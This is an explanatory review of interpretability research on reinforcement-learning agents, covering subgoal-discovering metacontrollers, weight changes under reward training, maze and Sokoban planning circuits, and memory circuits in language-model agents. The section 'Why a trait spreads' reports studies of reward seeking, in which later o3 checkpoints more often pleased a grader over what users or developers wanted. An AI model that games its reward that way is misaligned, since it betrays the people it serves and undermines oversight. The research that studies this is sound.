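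Much of the navigation skill must come from the model, because the controllers worked better in models that had trained for longer on the original records. The controllers might still contain some of it, since they also learned from skilled agents.

### Finding the subgoals without labels

So far, the researchers had supplied the correct subgoal at every step. They next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to discover the subgoals itself. It reads the model's residual stream and produces a short code z, from which it builds the matrix U. A switch β, between 0 and 1, determines whether it keeps the old code or adopts a new proposal z̃:

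z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}

When β is 0, the controller stays the same, and when β is 1, a new one replaces it. The metacontroller was trained to help the model predict the recorded actions. During training, it could read the whole record, including later steps, because an agent's destination often becomes clear only afterwards. A penalty limited how much information the codes could carry, so the metacontroller couldn't copy the future actions into them.

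The metacontroller learned to keep β near 0 and make it jump towards 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent moved on to its next subgoal. It learned this without being given the number of subgoals or the times when they changed, and the training objective didn't directly reward infrequent switching.

The codes could also redirect the ant in new situations. When the researchers inserted a code for a particular colour partway through an episode, the ant's success rate at reaching that colour rose from 23% to 36%. For a transition that had never occurred in training, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. These effects are modest, partly because the researchers collected the codes from random trials without selecting them for quality.

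The discovery depended on training the sequence model first and then leaving it unchanged. When the sequence model and the metacontroller learned together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start.

### Six decisions instead of a hundred

Kobayashi and colleagues used the metacontroller to make learning from rewards easier. In their method, called internal reinforcement learning, a new policy chooses a code z instead of a move. The metacontroller turns the code into a controller, and the sequence model makes the moves until the switch triggers the choice of another code. The agent receives a single reward of 1 only if it completes the whole sequence of subgoals.

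Ordinary fine-tuning by reward changes the policy in proportion to

R × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where R measures how much better the episode went than average, and g_t is the change that would make decision t more probable. The same R multiplies every term, so the algorithm can tell useful decisions from useless ones only by averaging over many episodes.

The grid task allows up to 100 moves but has only six subgoals. If each decision adds the same amount of independent noise, the total variance is proportional to the number of decisions. Averaging it down to the same level would then take about 17 times as many episodes with 100 decisions as with six (100/6 ≈ 17). Kobayashi and colleagues make this argument more carefully for a single subgoal, showing that the variance grows with the number of moves in the ordinary method but not in theirs.

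Choosing subgoals also makes it easier to find a first success. With four options at each of six points, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so random choices would succeed about once in 4,096 attempts if the controllers always worked. The original model, choosing one move at a time, succeeded about once in a million attempts.

The researchers compared their method with several others, each with 30 runs.

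| Method | What it chooses | Result within a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | A controller for each subgoal | High success rate |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Every move | Failed to learn |
| Metacontroller forced to switch at every step | A controller for each move | Failed to learn |
| Metacontroller trained together with the model | A controller | Failed to learn |
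| CompILE, an earlier method for finding subgoals | A learned subroutine | Failed to learn |

Ordinary fine-tuning started from the same pretrained sequence model and used a close relative of GRPO, an algorithm common in training language models. The most informative comparison is with the metacontroller that had to switch at every step. It also had a high success rate at the start, so it found rewards to learn from, but it couldn't use them to improve its policy. This suggests that making fewer decisions helps with credit assignment as well as exploration.

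Much of the advantage may come from the tasks, which the researchers built from a few reusable subgoals, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from it before tests on larger models. The credit assignment also happens outside the sequence model, in the algorithm that trains the new policy. The sequence model provides the ability to reach each subgoal, but the new policy learns their order from rewards, so its success doesn't show that the sequence model could plan the order itself.

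## Which parts of a network does training by reward change?

When a network learns from rewards, the optimiser calculates how each weight affected the probability of the actions taken and adjusts the weight accordingly. Researchers can find which weights changed by comparing the network before and after training. It is harder to work out why those weights changed and what they now compute.

### How one reward changes many weights

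Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how policy-gradient algorithms train language models: the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and the optimiser takes a small step based on the scores. In its basic form, the step is

Δθ = η × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, η is the step size, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The advantage, A, is how much better the outcome was than expected. The last term gives, for each weight, how steeply log π(a | s) rises as that weight increases. The update makes the action more probable when A is positive and less probable when A is negative.

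Suppose an agent uses a tiny network to choose between left and right. One component's activation is 1 when there is cheese on the left, another's is 1 when a lamp is on, and each is 0 otherwise. The network multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into p, the probability of going left. When the agent goes left, the gradient for each weight is (1 − p) times the component's activation.

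Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5. In the first episode, the cheese is on the left and the lamp is on. The agent goes left and receives a reward of 1. The expected reward was 0.5, so A is 0.5. With η = 1, each weight rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. The lamp did not affect the reward, but its weight rises as much as the cheese weight.

In the second episode, the lamp is on but the cheese is on the right. The agent goes left and receives nothing, so A is −0.5. The cheese component is inactive, so its weight stays the same, while the lamp's weight falls by 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22.

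| | Cheese weight | Lamp weight | Chance of going left, lamp alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| After the first episode | 0.25 | 0.25 | 56% |
| After the second episode | 0.25 | 0.03 | 51% |

The optimiser could separate the two components only because the lamp was on without the cheese in the second episode. If the lamp had been on exactly when cheese was on the left, the two weights would always have changed together. The mazes with cheese near the top-right corner left a similar ambiguity. The post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* discusses a version of this idea for language models, in which training reinforces internal features alongside the outputs that earned the reward.

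In a deeper network, the gradient for an early weight also depends on the weights after it. A component with no working connection to the output therefore gets no credit, however useful its information might be.

The tokens in an answer don't all have the same effect on the weights, even when they all get the same advantage. The gradient for a chosen token's score contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, but 0.5 for one with a probability of 0.5. Tokens the model was unsure about therefore tend to change it more, whether or not they contributed to the success.

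### Few weights change, but in every layer

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released language models before and after training by reward or by preferences between answers. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had effectively the same values afterwards. A similar share of weights changed in nearly every weight matrix. The main exception was the layers that rescale activations, which hardly changed. A list of changed weights therefore doesn't identify a particular layer or circuit.

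In a further test, the researchers noted which weights had changed by the end of a full training run, then repeated the run while allowing only those weights to change. The second model solved 72.2% of the maths problems in MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the first, so the other weights evidently didn't need to change. But the researchers could identify the right weights only after a full run, and identifying them doesn't explain what any of them do.

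Many algorithms penalize moving too far from the original model, but this penalty doesn't seem to be why so few weights change. In one comparison, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. A much bigger factor was whether the training examples resembled what the model would have written itself. The table includes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

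| Model | Training method | Examples close to the model's own output? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reward (GRPO) | Yes | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | Yes | 81.4% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | No | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | No | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised, on selected answers of its own | Yes | 91.2% |

*Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a post its author describes as "watercooler talk", argues that reinforcement learning changes weights in a qualitatively different way from supervised training. The last row is evidence against this for the number of weights changed, because supervised training changed very few when the model itself generated the examples. The factor 1 − p may explain this, since a model's own answers consist largely of tokens to which it already assigns high probability.

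Some of the weights may appear unchanged only because of rounding. The models stored their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and Mukherjee and colleagues also counted differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Near 0.02, the values that bfloat16 can store are about 0.00012 apart, so if training moves such a weight by a total of 0.00005, the saved value will be the same as before.

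A lower learning rate would leave more weights below this threshold, so the optimiser's settings could explain part of the difference between training methods. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't always know these settings for the released models. But rounding can't be the whole explanation, because some supervised runs changed over 90% of the weights in the same format.

Rounding could also affect another finding. When they trained a model twice with different random seeds, about 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. They suggest the original model contains a structure that training partly reuses. However, bfloat16 stores small numbers more finely than large ones, so the same small weights would be more likely to register a change in every run. Repeating the comparison with weights saved at higher precision would test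 whether rounding contributes to the overlap.

The changes also had nearly full rank. In the four models reported, their rank, or number of independent directions, was over 99% of the maximum. Yet *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-1 part of the change, with a single direction in each matrix, accounts for most of the improvement in reasoning. In its tests on 13 models, this part also developed so steadily that researchers could extrapolate it from early in training and keep over 96% of the reasoning performance.

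Both findings can be true. If a matrix changes by 10 in one direction and by 0.01 in all the others, the change has full rank, but one direction accounts for nearly all of it. Small changes scattered across a large matrix also tend to have full rank, whether or not they matter. The rank-1 result is more useful for finding a mechanism because researchers can remove or restore a single direction and see what happens, though the result doesn't show what that direction represents.

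### Stages that behaviour hides

Comparing a network before and after training leaves out what happened in between. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, followed small networks through training. Each controlled a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid and earned a reward for reaching the cheese, with more for getting there sooner. In the main experiment, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%. The mouse's behaviour typically went through three phases:

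1. It moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese when that was on a shortest path.
3. It took a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it was.

The researchers divided each network into six components: three convolutional blocks that process the picture of the grid, two later layers and a final layer that scores the moves. They measured each component's complexity by sampling slightly different values for its weights and seeing how much this raised the regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the agent's own. A component counts as simple if many of its weights can vary without raising the regret.

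A component's susceptibility to a starting position measures how its complexity responds when that position becomes slightly more common:

susceptibility ≈ change in complexity / small increase in the position's frequency

The value is positive if the component would become more complex and negative if it would become simpler. The researchers can estimate the value from the same kind of samples, without retraining the network. *Structural Inference* (2025) had used the measure on small language models, with pieces of text instead of starting positions.

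In phase 1, most of the complexity was in the last two layers, as expected from a network that ignores the picture. In phase 2, the complexity of the convolutional blocks rose sharply and began to make up most of the total.

At the start of phase 3, the mouse could reach the cheese from anywhere, but the susceptibilities fell into two groups, with lower values for starting positions below and to the right of the cheese, where heading for the corner had already worked. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network kept a simpler routine for these positions and added a more complex one for the rest. During phase 3, the two groups gradually merged and the spread of the susceptibilities shrank by a factor of 7.1 on average, even though the policy hardly changed.

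Steering gave some independent support for this account. On average, it was harder to steer the network away from the directions identified by the susceptibilities than from the others.

Some patterns in the susceptibilities may come from the task instead of the network. Even in phase 1, the susceptibilities differed between positions from which the mouse could reach the cheese and positions from which it couldn't. The researchers describe this as a latent geometric "understanding". But susceptibilities depend on regret, and small changes to the weights affect regret most easily where the mouse already reaches the cheese some of the time. The susceptibilities could therefore differ between these positions even if the network made no distinction between them.

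An experiment on the training data provides stronger evidence. The susceptibilities had highlighted positions with the cheese just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse on the left edge, and the mirror images of these positions. When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, 67 of 100 networks reached phase 3, compared with 89 of 100 when they removed a control set of positions and 96 of 105 when they removed nothing. Perhaps the highlighted positions help because a mouse that heads for the corner misses the cheese by only one square, so a small change in behaviour is enough to earn the reward.

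The same rewards can also lead to different internal structures. The researchers trained another 101 networks with the cheese equally likely to be anywhere. In 79.2% of them, one or two directions from the cheese to the mouse stood out in the susceptibilities partway through training. These directions varied from run to run and depended mostly on the random starting weights. All four directions are equivalent in the task, so the rewards alone can't explain why particular ones stood out.

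*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers a theory of why such stages appear. It proves that an idealised Bayesian learner should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. How this relates to ordinary gradient-based training is an open problem. The method has also been coarse so far. Its components are whole blocks or layers, whereas the cheese-tracking channels found by Mini and colleagues were individual channels within a layer.

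### Why a trait spreads

Training can also make a general tendency, or trait, more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures behind such changes. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on several models and training set-ups.

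Variety in the training environments might matter because it limits how often a narrow habit can be reinforced. Suppose training includes 1,000 rewarded episodes spread evenly over 100 environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced at most 10 times, compared with up to 1,000 times for a strategy that works in all of them. With only two environments, the habit could be reinforced up to 500 times, so the general strategy would have a much smaller advantage.

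*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy model of this process, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. A comment on the post points out that this result requires learning in one environment to carry over to the others. Otherwise, the general strategy in the example would also get only 10 reinforcements in each environment and would have no advantage.

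How common a strategy is at the start matters too, because a policy-gradient algorithm can reinforce only what the model actually tries. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per strategy, the average change in a strategy's score is proportional to

p × (R − R̄)

where p is the strategy's probability, R its reward and R̄ the average reward. Suppose a model uses one successful strategy 9% of the time and another 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so R̄ is 0.1. The first strategy's score changes in proportion to 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the second's in proportion to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. Both work equally well, but the more common one gains nine times as fast. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such dynamics as "rich-get-richer".

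Evidence that real models become reward seekers is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training by reward, and found no such effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't directly test the prediction about variety. A direct test would train copies of the same model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of computation for each.

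Even if confirmed, a theory of this kind could explain why reward-seeking became more common, but it would not identify the features or weights in the network that produce it.

### From a reward back to a circuit

To trace a reward to a circuit, researchers would first need to know which action earned it. Records of an agent's behaviour may not be enough to establish this. Zhang proves that if the agent's choice depended on something the records omit, it can be impossible to tell from them even whether an action helped or hurt.

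For example, suppose a software agent restarts a server in half of its attempts, depending on a hidden fault, and every attempt succeeds. If the attempts with a restart would have failed without one, and a restart would have done no harm in the others, then restarting raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. If the attempts with a restart would have succeeded anyway, and a restart would have ruined the others, then restarting lowers the rate by 50 points. The records are identical in both cases. Zhang's solution is to restore the same situation, including its hidden parts, and try both actions.

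The next step is to find which weights changed because of that reward. Researchers can record every update, but later updates may reverse earlier ones. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, about 8% of the weights received updates that cancelled out by the end. An update also changes what the agent does next, and therefore what it learns from later. *RL-IF* (2026) addresses how to track the influence of training data in this setting.

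Finally, researchers would have to show what the changed weights compute, as they did for parts of the Sokoban network. For that network, they know roughly when some of the planning weights appeared, but not which levels or rewards produced them. By contrast, Elliott and colleagues showed that particular starting positions helped a new behaviour emerge, but did not identify the circuit behind it.

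A maze-solving network would be a good place to link particular training experiences to a known component. Researchers could remove selected episodes from training, check whether the cheese-tracking channels still form, and repeat the experiment from many random starting weights. This would not yet link a single reward to a single weight.

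## How far do these findings carry beyond the networks studied?

Taufeeque and colleagues identified a planning method in the weights of one Sokoban network. A network trained from different random weights, with a different design or on a different game might learn a different method. Researchers have tried several of these changes, mostly with coarser tests than those used on the original network.

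### More training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks of the same design, each trained separately. They had labelled the first network's 96 channels by hand. For the new networks, they wrote a rule that labels each channel by comparing its activations with the moves that follow. A channel is labelled box-movement if, in over 95% of comparisons, it is more active where the agent will push a box in a given direction than where it won't. A channel is labelled long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than it predicts the next move.

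| Network | Box-movement channels | Agent-movement channels | Long-term | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

All of the networks also had kernels that extend paths forwards and backwards, and in most networks each direction strengthened itself and weakened the others. The method is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

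The counts are rough, though. In the original network, the rule identified 31 box-movement channels, while the researchers had found 20 by hand, and its F1 score for box and agent channels was 73.7%. The rule can detect only the kinds of channel that the original network had, so it would miss a new mechanism in one of the others. The comparison also relies on the channels' predictions and on averaged kernels, which are weaker evidence than the edits that changed the original agent's moves.

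### Other designs for the same game

Bush and colleagues tested two recurrent networks. One had a single layer that ran nine times before each move, and it solved 84.9% of new levels. The other had nine layers that each ran once, and it solved 94.2%. Probes could read the planned directions in both networks, and adding the probes' vectors changed the agents' routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that even a network with one layer that runs once represents a plan, but only for the short term.

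Removing the network's memory is a bigger change. A ResNet, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, keeps no memory between moves. Guez and colleagues found that ResNets played Sokoban less well than their best recurrent networks and could not carry an unfinished plan from one move to the next.

Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks and probed each block. The probes for box directions improved until about block 10, and the probes for agent directions improved until about block 16. The network may therefore work out the boxes' routes before the agent's, using successive blocks much as the recurrent network uses successive ticks. In two of the four levels they show, the decoded plan was correct by block 10.

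Steering worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan in the first block and then refines it. But that block is also close to the picture of the board, so the vector for "never" might make later blocks treat a square as blocked. The agent would then take the long route because its representation of the board had changed, not because the vector had altered a plan. Bush and colleagues call the ResNet results preliminary.

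### A game without a fixed end point

Bush and colleagues also trained the original recurrent design on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it. The probe for agent directions that had worked in Sokoban found little. After some experimenting, they found that they could decode which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps. A probe that also decoded the direction of each step did much better with a 3-by-3 patch of activations than with one square.

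The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a pill or to a ghost the agent could eat. The agent also seemed to change large parts of its plan more readily than in Sokoban. These results come only from probes, whose scores were fairly low, perhaps because the agent plans as far as its next target, which may be more or less than 16 steps away.

The search succeeded only after the researchers changed the question, which is a problem for any new task. Stopping after the first probe would have led them to conclude that the agent had no plan, but if they had tried hundreds of definitions, one might have fitted by chance. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

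### An agent with a built-in world model

Unlike the Sokoban agent, DreamerV3 is model-based by design and learns a model of its environment. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts that store and use its memory by searching for a mask that marks each weight to keep or remove. The smallest circuits kept only 0.16% of the weights and performed the task as well as the whole network. Editing the agent's behaviour through such circuits succeeded 90% of the time on average.

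These circuits appear early in training, and applying a mask to an undertrained agent can improve its play. This improvement means that the choice of which weights to keep contributes to performance, so the circuit may be partly a product of the search for a mask. Other masks might work equally well, since several circuits can often reproduce the same behaviour. The circuits' small size is still good evidence that the task needs only a fraction of the network.

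### Foraging agents and methods from neuroscience

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a more demanding task called ForageWorld. An agent forages in an arena of 96 by 96 squares but sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It earns rewards for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Food patches run out and refill, predators chase the agent, and each episode has a new arena. The agent is model-free and uses a recurrent network of 512 units.

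The researchers analysed the agent much as neuroscientists analyse a foraging animal. They first divided its path into phases. The agent began with loops out from its starting point and back, then switched to more direct trips between food patches it had already found. They also fitted a statistical model to its choices and found that it favoured patches it had visited recently and those where it had seen more cows, its food, and avoided patches where it had met predators.

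Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained a linear decoder on the 512 activations to estimate where the agent had been or would be, relative to its starting point. For positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, the decoder beat a baseline derived from how far agents usually move. They take this as evidence of implicit planning.

The agent's current position could explain some of this success. An agent at the edge of the arena can only stay there or move inwards, and the agents often return to their starting point, so an agent's current position helps predict where it will be in 50 steps. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because estimates of past and future positions relied on partly different units, especially over longer periods.

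The finding also depended on training the agent to report its present position as well as earn rewards. Without this extra objective, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agent performed worse in large arenas. Reward alone therefore produced neither a position signal nor a plan that the decoder could read.

In a post with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) concede that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish an agent that plans its route to food from one that decides moment by moment. Decoding the agent's future position helps tell the two apart, but settling the question would require steering that decoded position.

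### Do language models use more layers as a task gets longer?

A language model that works as an agent acts in turns. It writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and continues, so the text it has to process grows with every turn. Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, measured how models use their layers during such tasks, which involved research, programming and tables. They skipped one layer s and calculated how much this changed each later layer l:

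effect of s on l = largest value of ‖C − C′‖ / ‖C‖

C is what layer l normally adds to the residual stream, and C′ is what the same layer adds when the researchers skip layer s. They take the largest value across positions in the text.

Skipping a layer of Qwen3-30B mostly had local effects in the first turn of a programming task. By the fourth turn, the effects spread through nearly the whole network, and layers 10 to 45 had become much more important for later predictions. The pattern also appeared in two separate sets of tasks, and when Qwen3 processed a record that another model, MiniMax-M2, had generated.

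Cui and Luo also compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the residual stream. A contribution reinforces the stream if it points in the same direction and corrects it if it points in the opposite direction. Later turns had more switches between reinforcement and correction. The next table shows the depth in the network at which the last lasting switch to reinforcement occurred and the depth at which the model's predictions approached their final form.

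| Model | Last switch to reinforcement | Predictions near final form |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, two versions | 40–42% | 92–98% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 26–47% | 89–100% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 28–74% | 67–89% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of task. GLM's switch came at 28% in research tasks but at 74% in programming and table tasks, so a result about layers in one model or task may not hold in another.

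Cui and Luo attribute the wider use of layers to more complex reasoning, but they report no control for text length. Their measure takes the largest effect at any position, and later turns have more positions. If each position had a 1% chance of showing a large effect, a text of 100 positions would contain at least one 63% of the time, and a text of 1,000 almost always. A comparison with simple questions padded to the same length would help separate the effect of complexity from that of length. Even if complexity is the cause, the measure shows that layers depend on one another more, which could reflect remembering and copying as well as planning.

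### Circuits for an agent's memory

Some agents also keep notes between conversations. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied mem0, a system that calls a language model separately for three jobs. "Write" extracts facts from a conversation, "Manage" decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact, and "Read" answers a question using the stored facts.

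For each job, they used transcoders to find features that recurred across many inputs. They zeroed the top ten and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changed. The table gives the difference between this change and the change from zeroing random active features in the same layers.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
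| Qwen3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, the researchers could detect a circuit for managing memories but none for extracting or using them. In two Gemma 3 models, the managing circuit also became detectable before the others. One reason may be that managing requires choosing among only four words, while extracting and using memories require open-ended text. In A-MEM, another memory system, the Write operation produces more structured output, and its circuit was already detectable in the smallest model.

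The smallest model still answered 34% of questions correctly, so something in it must extract and use facts. The method may miss circuits that are spread over many features. It also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain how the model computes them.

Larger models also seem to spread a function across more features. In the 4B model, zeroing 100 Write features instead of ten barely increased the effect (from 0.697 to 0.721), but in the 8B model it rose from 0.224 to 0.358. A technique that works at one size can also fail at another size in the same model family. Amplifying the Write and Read features consistently improved the agent's memory only in the 8B model. In the 4B model, multiplying them by five cut the agent's recall of facts from 83.8% to 21.8%.

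### When the plan is in the text

Agents like these pass intermediate results between calls as text, so an analysis of the activations in one call can miss a mistake made in an earlier one. In one example from Mao and colleagues, the smallest model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. A later Read call would receive the wrong record and could process it without error, so a researcher who examined only that call might find no fault in it.

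Written reasoning has the same effect on planning. Suppose a programming agent writes that it could change either the parser or the test data, that changing the parser would break another feature, and that it will therefore change the data. It has compared the consequences of two options. When it issues the command several hundred tokens later, it only has to look up the decision. Probing the activations at that point might reveal the next action, and steering them might change it, but they need not contain the rejected option or the reason for rejecting it. A researcher could therefore conclude that the model acts without evaluating anything, although the agent as a whole had evaluated both options in its written reasoning.

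Writing also removes a limit on the length of a computation. The Sokoban network can make nine updates in sequence before it moves, while a language model can write down a result and send it through all its layers again, so no single pass has to do all the planning. This may partly explain why Arghal and colleagues could decode longer runs of future moves from GPT-OSS-20B before it reasoned in writing than afterwards.

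Reading the text fills only part of the gap, because it doesn't show how the model came up with the two options or whether the stated reason determined the choice. A model may also fail to act on information it has, as the mismatch between decoded values and choices suggested. A useful test would be to change the decision in the text and see whether the command changes too. If it does, researchers should then look for planning in the activations at the points where the model wrote down the options.

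Mao and colleagues tried to trace errors back to the job that caused them. When the system gave a wrong answer, they repeated the Read call three times, each time removing the features associated with one job, and blamed the job whose removal mattered most. In the 8B model, this method identified the right job in 76.2% of 193 failures. Another language model, given the record of the whole process, identified it in 73.1%, or about six fewer failures. The labels used to judge both methods came partly from a language model, whose labels matched human ones 79–84% of the time.

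### Explaining one prompt or every input

Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their account with work on language models, including the study of rhymes in Claude. The attribution graph for the "rabbit" couplet applies only to that text, so a different poem needs a new graph. But the plan extension kernels have the same weights on every board, including untested ones.

This makes a weight-based account more general, but it doesn't guarantee the result on a new input. The kernels were the same on large boards, yet paths faded before they connected. Researchers can also extend a local explanation by repeating the analysis on more prompts. Mao and colleagues traced 200 graphs for each job. In the 8B model, a group of late features shared by Write and Read appeared in 45 of 60 held-out graphs. That supports a claim about a kind of prompt, although the other 15 graphs lacked the group.

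Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that language models are more complex than their network, but the algorithms that researchers have explained in language models are mostly simpler than the one in their network. A detailed account of how a language model produces one rhyme is therefore not yet comparable to an account of how a network plays a whole game.

### A board that matches the network

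Because the Sokoban network's memory is laid out like the board, researchers knew where to look for the plan for a particular square and could read it with a probe of 160 weights. If the plan could be anywhere in a layer, a probe would need to read all 2,048 activations with 10,240 weights, which would give it much more capacity to compute the answer itself. The shared layout also made the network's weights easier to interpret, because a shift of one square in a kernel corresponds to one step in the game.

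The chess network also has a vector for every square. ForageWorld's 512 units have no such layout, and the researchers could decode position from them only after training the agent to report it. Bush and colleagues expect their square-by-square method to fail for many agents, such as those that use ordinary layers to control simulated robots. They suggest probing a whole layer instead and choosing labels that suit the task. For the game Breakout, these might be the bricks an agent intends to remove with its next ten hits. The right labels are less obvious for software repair, because the possible steps depend on the program.

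### The difference in size

The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, and about 0.8 million of them are in the final part, which turns the finished plan into a move. The Qwen3 model that Cui and Luo studied has 30 billion weights, about 23,000 times as many as the whole Sokoban network, although it uses only some of them for each token.

Labelling by hand can't scale from the Sokoban network to a language model like Qwen3 8B. At ten minutes each, the Sokoban network's 96 channels would take 16 hours. The transcoders for Qwen3 8B have 163,840 features in each of 36 layers, about 5.9 million in all, which would take 112 years of continuous work. Automatic rules like the one used for the additional Sokoban networks could be faster, but that rule worked because the researchers already knew which future moves to compare with the activations.
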